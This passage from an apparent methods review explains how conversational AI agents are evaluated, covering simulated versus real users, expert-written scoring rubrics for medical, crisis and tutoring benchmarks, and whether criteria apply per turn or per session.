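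Playing someone in crisis for that long is hard on the actor. Rein and colleagues used only testers who had volunteered for adversarial work, and gave them access to support. Even simpler parts cost more to act than to simulate. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, allowed participants 35 to 40 minutes for four customer-service conversations. At $12 an hour, the rate Zheng and colleagues paid their raters, that is about $2 per conversation, compared with about 2.5 cents for simulation in the snowball experiments. A clinician or professional actor would charge far more than $12 an hour.

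While developing an AI tutor, Perczel, Chow and Demszky (2025) concluded that even testers who knew the subject well, themselves included, imitated students poorly. *TeachLM*, their paper, also reports that a team at Google paid contractors to impersonate students and found the conversations too noisy to use for training.

Logs avoid the acting problem, but they record only how users talked to the agent in use at the time. In logs used by Perczel and colleagues, students produced 29.9% of the words with human tutors and 10.5% with an earlier tutor built on GPT-4. If people change this much with the tutor, a log from one agent is a weak guide to what they would have said to another. Testing a new agent on logged conversations means reusing the old messages as a fixed script, and those messages may not fit the new agent's replies.

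### Checking simulated users against people

McKinney and colleagues note that simulated users typically need their own validation. One way is to compare their messages with those of real users. Perczel and colleagues did this for a simulated student and found that the ordinary version, a model instructed to act as a student, matched real students poorly. It wrote 66 words and asked 1.91 questions per turn, while real students using the GPT-4 tutor wrote about 25 words and asked about 0.44 questions.

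They then *fine-tuned* the model, training it further on the students' side of real tutoring sessions. Each project in the training data had its own identifying code. The researchers could have the model imitate a particular student by putting that project's code in the instructions, along with facts the student had revealed. As training went on, message length, the number of questions and the student's share of the conversation all moved towards the figures for real students using GPT-4.

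This is a clear improvement, but the researchers also used those figures to choose which version of the student to keep, so the match is not an independent test. Message length is also a poor measure of what matters most in tutoring. A simulated student can write 25-word messages and still understand every explanation immediately, which would make a bad tutor look effective.

Asking people whether the messages seem natural is a more direct check. Zheng and colleagues had three raters judge each of 421 simulated user turns from 125 conversations. At least two of the three rated 82.1% of the turns as natural, and all three rated only 2.6% as unnatural. But agreement between raters was hardly better than chance (coefficient 0.057). Such coefficients tend to be low when nearly all the ratings fall on one side, so this one somewhat overstates the disagreement. Still, one rater found 11.9% of turns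 natural and another found 100%, although they saw different conversations.

The 82.1% is therefore reasonable evidence that most of the messages don't strike most readers as strange, but it isn't good evidence about which messages are odd. Naturalness also concerns only how a message reads in context. Raters could find a polite clarification natural even if most real users would have given up by then.

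### Real and simulated customers with the same agent

The strongest check of simulated users is to have the same agent talk to them and to people, then compare the results. Two studies from 2026 did this with τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles requests to an airline or a shop and a program checks whether the final database is right. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. They scored each simulator from 0 to 100 by averaging six measures. Four cover the user's behaviour, namely their style and how they share information, seek clarification and react to errors. The other two cover whether the agent succeeds about as often as it does with human users and whether it gets similar ratings from them.

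Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator scored 76.0. Simulated users were too polite and uniform and gave information too early. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly changed course, while people would push back. The agent succeeded more often with simulated users than with people. GPT-5.1, playing the customer, also overrated the agent by 18% of the scale overall.

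Stronger models were not reliably better at simulating customers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.0, below GPT-4o-mini at 72.1. Four small models fine-tuned to simulate users or sound human scored between 46.9 and 67.2, so the success of the fine-tuned student may depend on having transcripts from the right setting.

Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated users can either understate or overstate an agent's success. They chose 18 shop tasks on which the agent's success rate with a simulated user was spread evenly from 0 to 100%, averaging 50%. With participants in the United States, the average was fairly close, at 45.2%, but the rates for particular tasks were not. The agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with people on tasks it had always failed in simulation, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation. Part of the gap on the hardest tasks is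 probably a selection effect, because they were picked for failing all five simulated runs and some would have succeeded on a sixth. That doesn't explain the drop on the moderate tasks.

The average also hid a difference between groups of users. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Over the full set of 115 shop tasks, replacing one simulator with another raised the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%, so two teams using different simulators could report scores about nine points apart for the same agent.

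In both studies, the "real" users were paid participants acting out instructions. They didn't actually need to change a flight, so customers who do might be even less patient.

Neither study shows whether the ranking of agents depends on the kind of user, because each used only one agent. Testing this requires several agents and both human and simulated users. In *PRISM-X* (2026), people and simulated versions of them each rank the same four models. In one condition the simulated user ranks the models from the person's conversations, and in the other it first holds new conversations with them. An evaluator can compare the two conditions to tell whether a simulated user judges differently from the person or gets different replies from the models.

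Agents' rankings can change when a simulated user behaves differently, which is good indirect evidence that an unrealistic simulator can distort them. In Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, the user needs certain harmless information, and the score is the share of it that the agent provides at some point. When the user explained the innocent purpose, GPT-OSS-120B scored 52.5% and Mixtral-8x7B 45.1%. When the user only complained, rephrased or gave brief acknowledgements, GPT-OSS-120B scored 15.3% and Mixtral-8x7B 27.8%. A simulator that explains itself more readily than real users do could therefore rank GPT-OSS-120B higher even if Mixtral-8x7B would give real users more of the information they need.

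The rules of the conversation can also change which model scores higher. On AskBench's questions with false claims, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.0% and a small model trained to correct such claims scored 54.8%. Zhao and colleagues also ran a strict version in which the agent had to ask a question first and answer second. Gemini answered straight away in 387 of 400 cases and its score fell to 1.0%, while the small model scored 26.0%.

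A team choosing between agents should have people talk to at least the two closest candidates, using the same sample of tasks that the simulated user was given. If the agents rank in the same order with people as with the simulated user, the team has some reason to trust the simulator for the larger comparison. If the order differs, running more simulated conversations will make the scores more precise without correcting the ranking.

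## Writing the criteria with experts

Once the conversations exist, someone has to decide what a good one contains. Experts can do this in eight steps:

1. Fix the domains of performance, such as history-taking or safety.
2. Write criteria for each case within those domains.
3. Reduce each criterion to one behaviour that is either present or absent.
4. Give each criterion a weight.
5. Add criteria for harmful acts.
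6. Try the rubric on a few conversations.
7. Rewrite whatever the raters read differently.
8. Freeze the rubric, and only then score the agents.

### From a patient case to a rubric

Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues (2026) followed most of this order in *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice*, which tests AI co-clinician, a Google agent that talks to patients and examines them over live video. Physicians at two American teaching hospitals wrote 20 cases, which medical residents acted out. Each case specified the diagnosis, the dangerous alternatives the doctor had to rule out, and the facts the patient would reveal only if asked. The physicians also linked each hidden fact to the decision that depended on it. This makes the criteria much easier to write, because the case already contains the reason for asking each question.

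The physicians chose the domains before they wrote any criteria. The seven domains in the finished rubrics are history-taking, physical examination, clinical reasoning, communication, treatment, triage (deciding how urgently the patient needs care) and warning signs. Without a list like this, experts tend to write many criteria about whatever comes to mind first and none about the other domains.

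Within each domain, an item had to meet three conditions: a rater could verify it from the recording alone, omitting the behaviour could plausibly change the patient's assessment or care, and the wording allowed for different good styles. The physicians therefore separated what every doctor must do, such as sending a patient to hospital in an emergency, from matters of phrasing and order.

In one case, a construction worker complains of upper back pain but has actually torn a tendon in his shoulder. The rubric has 14 items. Five cover the physical exam, including a shoulder-strength test that the doctor has to guide the patient through on camera. One is whether the doctor has ruled out a heart attack or a tear in the aorta.

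### One behaviour per line

Shah and colleagues scored each item 0, 1 or 2 instead of yes or no, and described what earned each score. In history-taking, a doctor gets 0 for never asking about a symptom, 1 for asking without detail and 2 for exploring it fully. This gives partial credit, but raters have to agree on how much detail is enough.

The middle score can also hide which half of a combined item went wrong. One item in the shoulder rubric reads "Avoids unnecessary imaging or misdiagnosis as simple muscle strain". A doctor who diagnoses correctly but orders a needless scan would presumably get 1, as would one who orders no scan but gets the diagnosis wrong. Splitting the item into two yes-or-no criteria would let a developer tell these doctors apart.

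When a rubric has no weights, splitting an item into more criteria makes it count for more of the total score. Shah and colleagues added up the points without weighting them. In the shoulder case, the examination is worth 10 of the 28 points and the check for a heart attack is worth 2, although missing a heart attack is far worse than skipping a test of shoulder movement. They also reported each domain separately, which reduces the problem.

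An expert can solve this by giving each criterion an explicit weight, based on which omission would be most worrying in the particular case. Some evidence suggests that the exact weights don't matter much for ranking models. When Rein and colleagues gave every criterion in DistressBench the same weight, none of the 25 models moved by more than two places. The weights matter more to a developer who reads the scores of individual conversations.

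### Criteria for harmful acts

If a rubric lists only good behaviours, a reply can give dangerous advice and lose no points for it. *MedRealMM* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) therefore allows weights from −20 to 20, with negative criteria for faults such as unsupported claims and unsafe recommendations. A reply's score is the sum of the weights of all criteria that apply to it, divided by the total of the positive weights. Negative scores are set to zero. The benchmark contains 5,620 real consultations from the Chinese health platform JD Health, in which patients had sent photographs or test results, and it grades a single next reply in each.

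DistressBench has no negative weights. Instead, its rubrics include criteria that give a reply credit for containing nothing dangerous. This choice greatly affects the scores of poor replies, as the headache conversation shows.

Suppose the user has just mentioned the blood thinner, and the rubric rewards telling the user not to take ibuprofen (weight 10), naming a warning sign that needs urgent care (8) and using plain language (2). One reply names the warning sign in plain language but says ibuprofen is fine. Another says only "I'm sorry to hear that". The table compares three ways of handling the harmful advice. Where harm has its own criterion, that criterion has a weight of 15.

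| Reply | No criterion for harm | Credit for avoiding harm | Penalty for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful warning, but approves ibuprofen | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Sympathetic and empty | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.10 |

Without a criterion for harm, the dangerous reply scores five times as much as the empty one. Giving credit for avoiding harm ranks them better, but the empty reply still gets nearly half marks. Penalizing harm gives the most sensible result here, although a score with a minimum of zero can't distinguish a bad reply from a much worse one.

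Penalties also changed the main result of MedRealMM. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 met more of the positive criteria than the physicians who had originally answered the patients, but the physicians scored higher because they triggered fewer of the negative criteria.

### Pilot, rewrite and freeze

Shah and colleagues tested their cases and rubrics with a trained patient actor. They looked for items that were ambiguous, repeated another item or missed an important clinical difference. They also reworded items so that one remark could not earn points in two domains. In a back-pain case, they made questions about fever, chills and intravenous drug use mandatory.

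They then wrote a scoring manual with definitions and examples. The raters scored the same encounters, compared results and settled their differences. The researchers finalised the rubric and the manual only after this, and then began the study. A team that keeps editing them after seeing the agents' scores can easily favour the agent it expects to win, even without meaning to.

Grading an expert's own reply is also useful during the pilot. Rein and colleagues graded the ideal replies that clinicians had prepared for DistressBench, and these earned 98.7% of the available weight. If an expert's reply fails a criterion, either the criterion or the reply needs another look. Because the clinicians had the rubric in front of them, their high score shows only that a reply can meet the criteria, which may still be the wrong ones.

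### General, dimension and case criteria

Experts can reuse some criteria across cases. *MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses three levels of criteria to grade models that listen and reply in speech. General criteria, such as relevance and correct grammar, apply to every reply. Dimension criteria depend on the ability the conversation tests: handling meaning, handling tone of voice or noticing background sound. Case criteria apply to a single conversation. A language model drafts them from the dialogue, and trained annotators review and refine them. Each reply is checked against seven to nine yes-or-no criteria, and its score is the share it meets.

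In the headache conversation, a general criterion might be "Uses no unexplained medical terms". A dimension criterion for medication safety might be "Asks about other medicines before recommending one", which would fit hundreds of other cases. "Tells the user not to take ibuprofen" is a criterion specific to this case.

General and dimension criteria let a developer compare an agent's performance across cases, and experts write them only once. However, a fluent model will pass most of the general ones. Because MTalk-Bench does not weight its criteria, a criterion about correct grammar counts as much as one about the main purpose of the conversation.

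The study by Shah and colleagues shows that general criteria can understate an agent's weaknesses or leave them out. The residents who played the patients graded every consultation with both the case rubric and a general form of five-point scales. The agent scored 81.7% and the physicians 90.0% on the general form's question about the management plan, but 69.2% and 88.3% on the case-specific treatment items. The general form had no separate question about warning signs, where the agent trailed by 20 points. In the depression case, for example, the agent failed to screen properly for self-harm.

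Shah and colleagues cite research on human medical trainees that is a serious argument against case checklists, because general ratings proved more reliable and more valid. They reply that AI systems are not human. The physicians' fluency varied with their confidence about a condition, whereas the agent remained articulate while leaving out essential questions, so a general impression is a poorer guide to the agent's competence. This is plausible, and the treatment scores support it, but the evidence comes from one agent and 20 cases chosen to require looking and listening.

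### Where criteria come from

Experts who write criteria from scratch decide both what matters and how to phrase it. This is manageable for 20 cases but takes a lot of expert time for thousands. HealthBench, which has 5,000 health conversations and more than 48,000 criteria, took 262 physicians to build. Many later projects have a language model write the first draft, and they differ in how much they leave to the experts.

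**Experts select.** In MedDialogRubrics, the test of medical interviewing, Gong and colleagues use experts mainly as a filter:

1. Software retrieves the parts of medical guidelines that bear on the patient's case.
2. A model drafts several sets of questions that a competent doctor would ask.
3. A second model scores each set for relevance, coverage, repetition, clarity and agreement with the guidelines. A separate check enforces fixed rules, such as covering the warning signs.
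4. If a set falls short, another model revises it using the feedback, and the set goes through the checks again.
5. Three experts independently vote to keep or delete each criterion, and can suggest changes. A criterion needs two votes to survive.
6. The system merges criteria that overlap and works in the experts' suggestions.

The result is more than 60,000 criteria, which implies at least 180,000 votes. Voting is quick enough to make a benchmark of this size possible. But experts who vote on a list may not notice what is missing from it, so the criteria will probably omit any question that both the guidelines and the model overlook.

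**Experts comment.** In MedRealMM, a model drafts the rubric from the consultation and the reply that the patient's physician sent. Other physicians point out missing criteria, wrong weights and overlooked risks, and a model revises the rubric. Zhou and colleagues ran three such rounds. Because the draft is based on one physician's reply, it may reward whatever that physician happened to mention. The review is supposed to catch such criteria, and the grader never sees the original reply.

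Psychologists have rated counsellors for decades, so evaluators of counselling agents can borrow their questionnaires. *CARE-Bench* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses three of them on conversations with 500 simulated clients based on published Chinese cases. The Working Alliance Inventory has 12 statements about whether client and counsellor trust each other and agree on goals and methods. A second questionnaire has 12 statements about empathy. The Counselor Competencies Scale rates 11 skills from 1 (harmful) to 5 (exceeds expectations). GPT-4o reads each finished dialogue and fills in all three.

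Borrowed scales save work and may include items that a new rubric would leave out. For example, one of the 11 skills is challenging clients to examine their own inconsistencies. Someone writing a checklist for a supportive chatbot could easily omit this skill, yet most of the models were bad at it because they tended to keep the conversation pleasant.

The alliance and empathy questionnaires are both worded for the client. "I believe counselor likes me" describes the client's own feelings. In CARE-Bench, GPT-4o has to infer those feelings from the transcript, and the client is a character played by another model. Research showing that the questionnaire works when real clients complete it is weak evidence that it works here. The competencies scale fits better because its items describe what the counsellor does, which an outside reader can judge.

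**Criteria learned from labelled conversations.** Two earlier methods started from conversations already labelled good or bad. SPUR (Lin, Neville and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to read conversations with known user satisfaction and extract the reasons users were pleased or displeased. The model condensed these reasons into a rubric and used it to score new conversations. RUBICON (Biyani, Bajpai and colleagues, 2024) did this for specialised assistants, such as those that help programmers. It generated a large pool of candidate criteria and kept those that best separated good conversations from bad ones.

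Learned criteria can reveal things users care about that experts never thought to ask about, but they can also miss what users overlook. A user with a headache may well give a thumbs up to a quick recommendation of ibuprofen, and a method that learns from such labels would reward it. The approach is therefore better suited to measuring satisfaction than safety.

None of these projects wrote rubrics for the same conversations in two ways, so there is no direct evidence about which way is best. DistressBench does, however, record how experts revise a model's draft.

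### DistressBench as a design

The 718 conversations in DistressBench cover 23 kinds of crisis, from suicidal planning to grief, with 20 to 41 conversations of each kind. The user sends only one message in 299 of them. Every criterion belongs to one of seven dimensions.

| Dimension | What a good reply does | Rubrics that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Recognises the distress and its type | 717 |
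| Actionable resources | Gives correct local sources of help, such as a crisis line | 714 |
| De-escalation | Offers practical steps that reduce distress | 704 |
| Compassionate engagement | Shows empathy without flattery or acting too human | 704 |
| Moralization | Avoids shaming or talking down to the user | 692 |
| Harmless response | Contains no dangerous or illegal suggestions | 689 |
| Disclaimers | Says that the agent is no clinician and cannot replace one | 669 |

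For most of the conversations, a licensed clinician or crisis counsellor wrote the user's messages and clinical notes. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a Google model, then drafted seven criteria from the notes, one for each dimension, and ranked them with weights from 1 to 7. The expert edited the criteria, deleted any that didn't apply, added others and set new weights from 1 to 20. The model then drafted an ideal reply to fit the revised rubric, and the expert edited that too. Finally, software flagged criteria that combined several behaviours, and human reviewers checked the rubric and the scenario.

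Rein and colleagues kept the original drafts of the rubrics for 659 of the conversations. Only 531 of the 4,613 criteria in those drafts appear word for word in the final rubrics, which contain 6,344 criteria. The other 59 conversations bring the total to 6,901.

These figures show that the clinicians did much more than approve the drafts, but they measure the changes only roughly. A criterion with one changed word counts as revised, so the 88.5% that did not survive verbatim may include many small edits. The 1,731 is a net increase after deletions, so the clinicians must have written more new criteria than that. The weights are clearer evidence of independent judgement, because every draft had weights totalling 28, while the totals in the finished rubrics range from 25 to 291.

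The draft still influenced what the experts wrote about. The model's instructions contained a fixed menu of seven dimensions, including disclaimers, so every draft had a disclaimer criterion, and 669 of the 718 finished rubrics have one. The clinicians evidently thought it unimportant, since they cut its share of the weight more than any other dimension's, to about 5%, but they usually left it in. They might not have added it if they had been writing from scratch, but they needed a reason to remove it from a draft. Rein and colleagues acknowledge that the criterion is so common because of their menu, not because clinicians decided case by case that it was needed.

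Including the disclaimer criteria lowered the models' scores slightly, by between 0.2 and 3.9 percentage points, and did not change their order. The median model met only 8.3% of the weighted disclaimer criteria, and 22 of the 25 models scored between 5.4% and 10.9% on them. One model scored 84.6%, which shows that the criteria were possible to satisfy.

A team can reduce the draft's influence on experts with little extra work by asking them to list what they would look for in a sample of cases before they see it. Criteria that experts list but the draft omits may need to be added, and criteria in the draft that no expert listed probably don't belong in every rubric.

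### The scoring formula

DistressBench turns a rubric into a score with one fraction:

**S = (w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + … + wₙℓₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)**

Here w is a criterion's weight, and ℓ is 1 if a majority of three LLM judges decides that the reply meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. Suppose a rubric has four criteria: giving the number of a crisis line (18), acknowledging the user's pain (12), suggesting a way to get through the next hour (6) and saying that the agent is not a clinician (4). A reply that does everything except give the number scores 22 out of 40, or 55%.

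Each model answers every conversation three times. Its final score is the average over the three attempts, then over all 718 conversations. An empty reply scores zero because it doesn't help someone in crisis.

Each conversation's score is divided by the total of its own weights, so all conversations count equally however large their weights are. Weights therefore aren't comparable between conversations. A criterion with a weight of 10 accounts for 40% of the score where the weights total 25, but about 3% where they total 291.

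Because each criterion has a dimension, evaluators can ask more specific questions than they could with only a total score. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for identifying a crisis, it missed at least one criterion for actionable resources. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these conversations and found that the model still offered some route to human help in 94.5%. The usual failure was general advice where the clinician wanted a specific service or safety step. A failed criterion shows only that the reply lacked one particular thing, so the evaluator may have to read the reply to learn how much that mattered.

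### Repairing weak criteria

The most common fault in a criterion is a word that leaves the whole judgement to the rater. *ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) gives the example "appropriately recommends urgent care". The rater has to decide what is appropriate, when the expert should have specified that in the criterion. The table applies this repair and two others to the headache conversation.

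| Weak criterion | Why raters could disagree | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriately recommends urgent care | One rater expects it for any headache, another only for an emergency | "Says that a sudden, severe headache needs emergency care" |
| Asks about other medicines and withdraws the ibuprofen advice | A reply may do only one of the two | "Asks about other medicines before recommending a painkiller" and "After learning of the blood thinner, tells the user not to take ibuprofen" |
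| Recognises the bleeding risk | The reply may act on the risk without mentioning it | "Says that ibuprofen can cause bleeding in someone on a blood thinner" |

The second repair also lets the evaluator use the criterion on new conversations. The original wording requires the agent to withdraw its suggestion of ibuprofen, so a careful agent that never suggested it will fail. The new wording works whether or not the agent suggested ibuprofen, since the user needs to hear the warning either way.

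Some criteria must depend on what happened earlier. Dhole and colleagues point out that an ordinary weighted checklist can't express conditions, alternatives or overrides. In their example, a patient's penicillin allergy should trigger extra checks that reward recommending other antibiotics and penalise recommending amoxicillin (a type of penicillin) without a caution. They have a model rewrite the rubric as a short program that applies such rules the same way every time.

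A rubric this exact produces the same verdict every time, but that verdict can still be wrong. Dhole and colleagues tested whether their programs could pick the better of two replies, where guessing would be right about half the time. On health questions, the best program was right 53% of the time, compared with 52% for a language model applying the same rubric in words and 64% for GPT-5.5 with no rubric. The test used general criteria, so programs built from detailed case criteria might do better.

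### Must a reply say that it recognises distress?

The third weak criterion in the table has the same fault as many criteria in DistressBench. When three clinicians graded a sample of replies, they agreed least on identification. They agreed slightly less when users stated their distress openly than when users only hinted at it, so hinting didn't cause the disagreement, although Rein and colleagues first suspected it did. The clinicians also agreed no more on criteria that quoted the user's words than on the rest, so the disagreement didn't come from vagueness about which words a criterion referred to.

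The remaining explanation is that the instructions did not specify whether a reply had to state a point explicitly or could imply it. For example, one criterion asks whether the reply "identifies that this could be a suicide attempt". A reply might tell the user to call an ambulance now and stay with someone, but never mention suicide. A clinician who wants the recognition stated will fail it, while one who thinks the advice makes the recognition obvious will pass it, and both readings are reasonable. Rein and colleagues reached this explanation by ruling out the other two and did not test it directly, but it fits the rest of their results. The clinicians agreed less about empathy and de-escalation, where they had to judge whether a reply had done something adequately, than about resources and disclaimers, where they only had to look for specific content.

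The better reading depends on what the experts want to measure. If it matters that the user feels understood, the criterion should require the reply to name the distress. If only the user's safety matters, it is enough for the reply to act on the distress, but then the rubric may not need a separate criterion for recognition. With a separate criterion, a reply that gives a crisis line would earn credit twice, once for the number and once for the recognition it implies.

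It is usually safer to write two criteria, one for what the reply explains and one for what it tells the user to do. In the headache case, one criterion would be explaining the bleeding risk and the other would be telling the user not to take ibuprofen. An agent that only gives the instruction then passes one and fails the other, and the experts can set the weights according to how much the missing explanation matters. If raters find such an ambiguity after the rubric is frozen, the team should issue a new version and grade every agent again, because scores based on different readings of the same criterion aren't comparable.

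## Deciding which criteria belong to a turn and which to the session

After writing the criteria, the experts have to decide whether a rater should apply each one to every reply or once to the whole conversation. A simple test is whether an expert could give a final verdict on the criterion right after a reply. If so, the criterion belongs to the turn, but if a later message could change the verdict, the criterion belongs to the session.

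"Asks about other medicines before recommending a painkiller" is a turn criterion because a question asked after the recommendation can't satisfy it. "Asks about other medicines" is a session criterion because an agent that hasn't asked may still do so in a later turn. Experts can often convert one kind into the other by adding or removing a deadline.

Raters need the whole conversation to score several qualities. Until it ends, they can't tell whether a doctor left out part of a patient's history, whether the agent recovered from a mistake, or whether the user got what they came for. Economy should also be scored by session, because a question that seems wasted at the third turn may matter at the sixth.

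It is less obvious whether consistency belongs to the turn or the session. *LearnLM* (2024), a study of tutoring with Google's Gemini models, had raters judge whole conversations on 29 statements, including that the tutor "avoids contradicting information from earlier parts of the conversation". A rater who knows the history could spot a contradiction as soon as it appears, but the later statement may be the right one. If the headache agent withdrew its ibuprofen advice, it would contradict its second reply, and a turn criterion against contradictions would penalise the most useful thing it did. A session criterion can instead require that the user isn't left with conflicting advice.

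Some criteria fit neither the turn nor the session. Mussabayev, Zavertyaev and colleagues (2026), who test AI tutors in *SIT-Eval*, reject the rule "Ensure the user feels supported" because only the user knows whether they feel supported. They recommend naming something a reader can see, such as acknowledging the user's frustration before giving the next hint.

### The headache criteria, sorted

The headache example had four criteria for each reply and one for the session. Safety of the advice, use of what the user has said, and clarity are turn criteria as written. "Asks for any information still needed" isn't one, because the agent could ask in its next reply. It has to be split into a turn criterion about the information needed for the advice in this reply and a session criterion about the information known by the end.

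| Criterion | Level | Verdict in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Is clear | Turn | All four replies pass |
| Uses what the user has said | Turn | Reply 2 fails |
| Asks for the information this reply's advice depends on | Turn | Reply 2 fails |
| Gives safe advice | Turn | Replies 2 and 3 fail |
| Finds out about other medicines before the end | Session | Passes, because the user volunteers the blood thinner |
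| Withdraws the ibuprofen advice | Session | Fails |
| Leaves the user knowing when to see a doctor | Session | Passes |

Reply 3 fails on safety whatever the agent says later, because the user may take a tablet before the next reply. If the agent had withdrawn its advice in reply 4, the session would have passed the withdrawal criterion while reply 3 still failed, and a developer could see that the correction came late. As it is, the agent loses marks at both levels for one omission, and the experts should allow for this when they set the weights.

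The agent never asked about other medicines, so passing it on finding out about them is generous. If the experts want to test whether it asks, they can treat the criterion as not applicable once the user has volunteered the answer.

### Turns where a criterion does not apply

Many turn criteria apply only to some turns. For example, a tutor can't correct a mistake that the student hasn't made. *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026), another test of AI tutors, has the judge enter −1 for "not applicable" in such turns. A tutor's score for a dialogue is its success rate over the applicable turns.

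The invented figures below show why the denominator must exclude turns with no student mistake. Each tutor has ten turns and recognises three quarters of its student's mistakes.

| | Mistakes made | Mistakes recognised | Applicable turns only | Other turns count as passes | Other turns count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor A | 4 | 3 | 75% | 90% | 30% |
| Tutor B | 8 | 6 | 75% | 80% | 60% |

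The tutors are equally good at this, but including the other turns makes either A or B look better, depending on how those turns are scored. The difference comes entirely from how often the students made mistakes.

Excluding these turns leaves some scores dependent on very few cases. If a student makes only one mistake, the tutor scores either 0 or 100%, and an average over dialogues gives that score the same weight as one based on eight mistakes. The tutor also affects the number of cases, because students will probably make fewer mistakes with a tutor that gives away the answers. Evaluators should therefore report the number of applicable turns along with the rate.

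Deciding that a criterion doesn't apply changes the denominator, so a rubric needs to define when each criterion applies. In EduFair-Bench, the instructions for human annotators treat a student who is unsure and commits to no answer as having made a mistake, but those for the LLM judge treat a student who is "only expressing uncertainty" as having made none. The two sets of instructions therefore lead to different denominators on such turns, though this may not have mattered much, since the judge and the annotators agreed closely in a trial.

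Some projects separate deciding whether a criterion applies from scoring it. For *AI-Driven Assessment of Human Tutors* (2026), researchers went through 2,063 lines of transcript, identified moments when a tutor had an opportunity to use a skill, and scored how well the tutor used it. The rubric in *REAT* (2026), a system for teaching mathematics, includes changing strategy when a student keeps struggling. A rater can mark this criterion as not applicable if the conversation so far is too short to tell whether a change was needed.

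### What the rater can see

A criterion can seem correctly assigned to a turn or a session and still be impossible to score if the rater doesn't see the part of the conversation it depends on. *Geist in the Machine* (Magee, 2026) describes an AI tutor for a course on Hegel and includes a companion paper, written by the AI system Claude Code, that evaluates the tutor. The first rubric had 14 criteria for each of the tutor's replies, including the learner's growth. The judge saw the conversation only up to the reply it was grading, so it couldn't see the learner's next message, where any growth would have shown. The companion paper calls the criterion "architecturally unscorable".

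The judge scored growth anyway. The average correlation between the 14 criteria was 0.776, which suggests that many of the scores, including those for growth, largely reflected a general opinion of the reply. A criterion that the model lacks the evidence to judge is easy to miss, because the model will usually still return a score.

Magee removed the criterion from the turn rubric. A separate rubric grades the learner's messages, including any signs that the learner has revised a position. Three criteria remain for the whole conversation: the overall shape of the teaching, how the tutor adapts over time, and how it ends the lesson. Most of the other session criteria were dropped because they largely repeated the turn scores.

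Another solution would have been to show the judge the learner's next message, but that changes what the criterion measures. A rater who sees that message is partly grading the student, who may be too tired to follow a good explanation or may politely give thanks for a poor one. The criterion also could never apply to the last reply, which has no next message. Evaluators who want to know both whether a reply was good and whether it worked can have the rater grade the reply first, then reveal the next message and ask a second question about the reply's effect.

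Hiding earlier dialogue from the judge also causes errors. Magee's companion paper reports that a judge shown only a tutor's reply mistook careful support of a confused learner for failure. The error disappeared when the judge could read the preceding dialogue.

*ToolTurns*, the benchmark for agents that use software tools, has a similar flaw. Each conversation contains three requests, and the judge decides whether the agent fulfilled each one by looking only at that part of the conversation. An agent that sensibly reuses a fact it looked up for the first request can therefore seem to have no evidence for its second answer. All nine models scored lower on the follow-up requests than on the first, and by the third request their scores had dropped by 2.1 to 16.2 percentage points. The researchers don't know how much of this drop comes from the missing evidence, so it is only weak support for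 the claim that agents get worse as a conversation goes on.

Showing a rater too much can also distort scores. In an earlier version of Magee's evaluation, the judge could read the tutor's internal deliberation, so tutors that had a second model criticising each draft could score higher simply because there was more reasoning to read. Later versions showed the judge only what the learner would see.

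### Grading tutors turn by turn

EduFair-Bench tests whether AI tutors teach all students equally well. A simulated student works through questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry with each of five tutors, for up to ten turns. The researchers tell the tutor one fact about the student (gender, immigration background, first language or family income), then compare dialogues on the same question in which only that fact differs. The student model does not receive this fact, so any systematic difference should come from the tutor.

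The judge makes five decisions about each of the tutor's turns:

- whether the tutor recognises the student's mistake
- whether it gives away the answer or a key step
- whether it leads the student through smaller steps
- whether it leaves the student with something specific to do
- whether it corrects the student gently

These criteria are separate because a reply can meet one and fail another. For example, a tutor may ask for a useful intermediate calculation but reveal half the answer in doing so. Over the whole conversation, software also measures the tutor's number of turns, its words per turn, the share of its turns that contain a question, and its words relative to the student's. None of these measures is good or bad in itself, but a consistent difference between groups would be a sign of unequal treatment that doesn't depend on the judge.

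Zhao and colleagues measure the gap between two groups by ranking the differences between paired dialogues by size and adding up the ranks that favour each group. The gap is the difference between the two sums, divided by their total, so 0 means neither group did better overall and 1 or −1 means every difference favoured the same group. They treat a gap of 0.10 as large enough to matter.

The gaps appeared in different behaviours in different subjects. In mathematics, the largest were in leading the student through steps (up to 0.144) and leaving the student with a specific task (up to 0.169), while the gaps in tone were at most 0.073. In physics, the gaps in tone ranged from 0.129 to 0.294. First language and immigration background generally made more difference than gender or income. TutorRL-7B is a version of the general model Qwen2.5-7B with extra training in teaching. In physics, its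 gap in tone was smaller than the original model's (0.163 against 0.294), but its gap in recognising mistakes was larger (0.212 against 0.150). One grade per dialogue would have combined these changes, and a developer might have concluded that the training just made the tutor a little fairer.

These figures average the size of the gaps and ignore their direction. They therefore don't show which students got the worse teaching, and they would be above zero even for a tutor that treated everyone alike. If only 100 pairs of dialogues differed on some measure, chance would produce an average gap of about 0.08 or 0.09, which is close to the threshold, so the larger gaps are more convincing than those just above 0.10.

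SIT-Eval covers a wider range of student behaviour. In ordinary transcripts, some situations are too rare to give a reliable score, so Mussabayev and colleagues create them deliberately. There are nine, including a vague answer, a distraction, an outburst of worry and a correct final solution. Twelve rules, written with teaching specialists, set out what a good tutor does, and each rule applies only in certain situations. Each turn works like this:

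1. Software picks one of the nine situations, all equally likely, and instructs a simulated student to act it out.
2. The tutor replies.
3. An LLM judge checks that the student did as instructed. If not, the turn doesn't count.
4. The judge passes or fails the reply on the rules for that situation.

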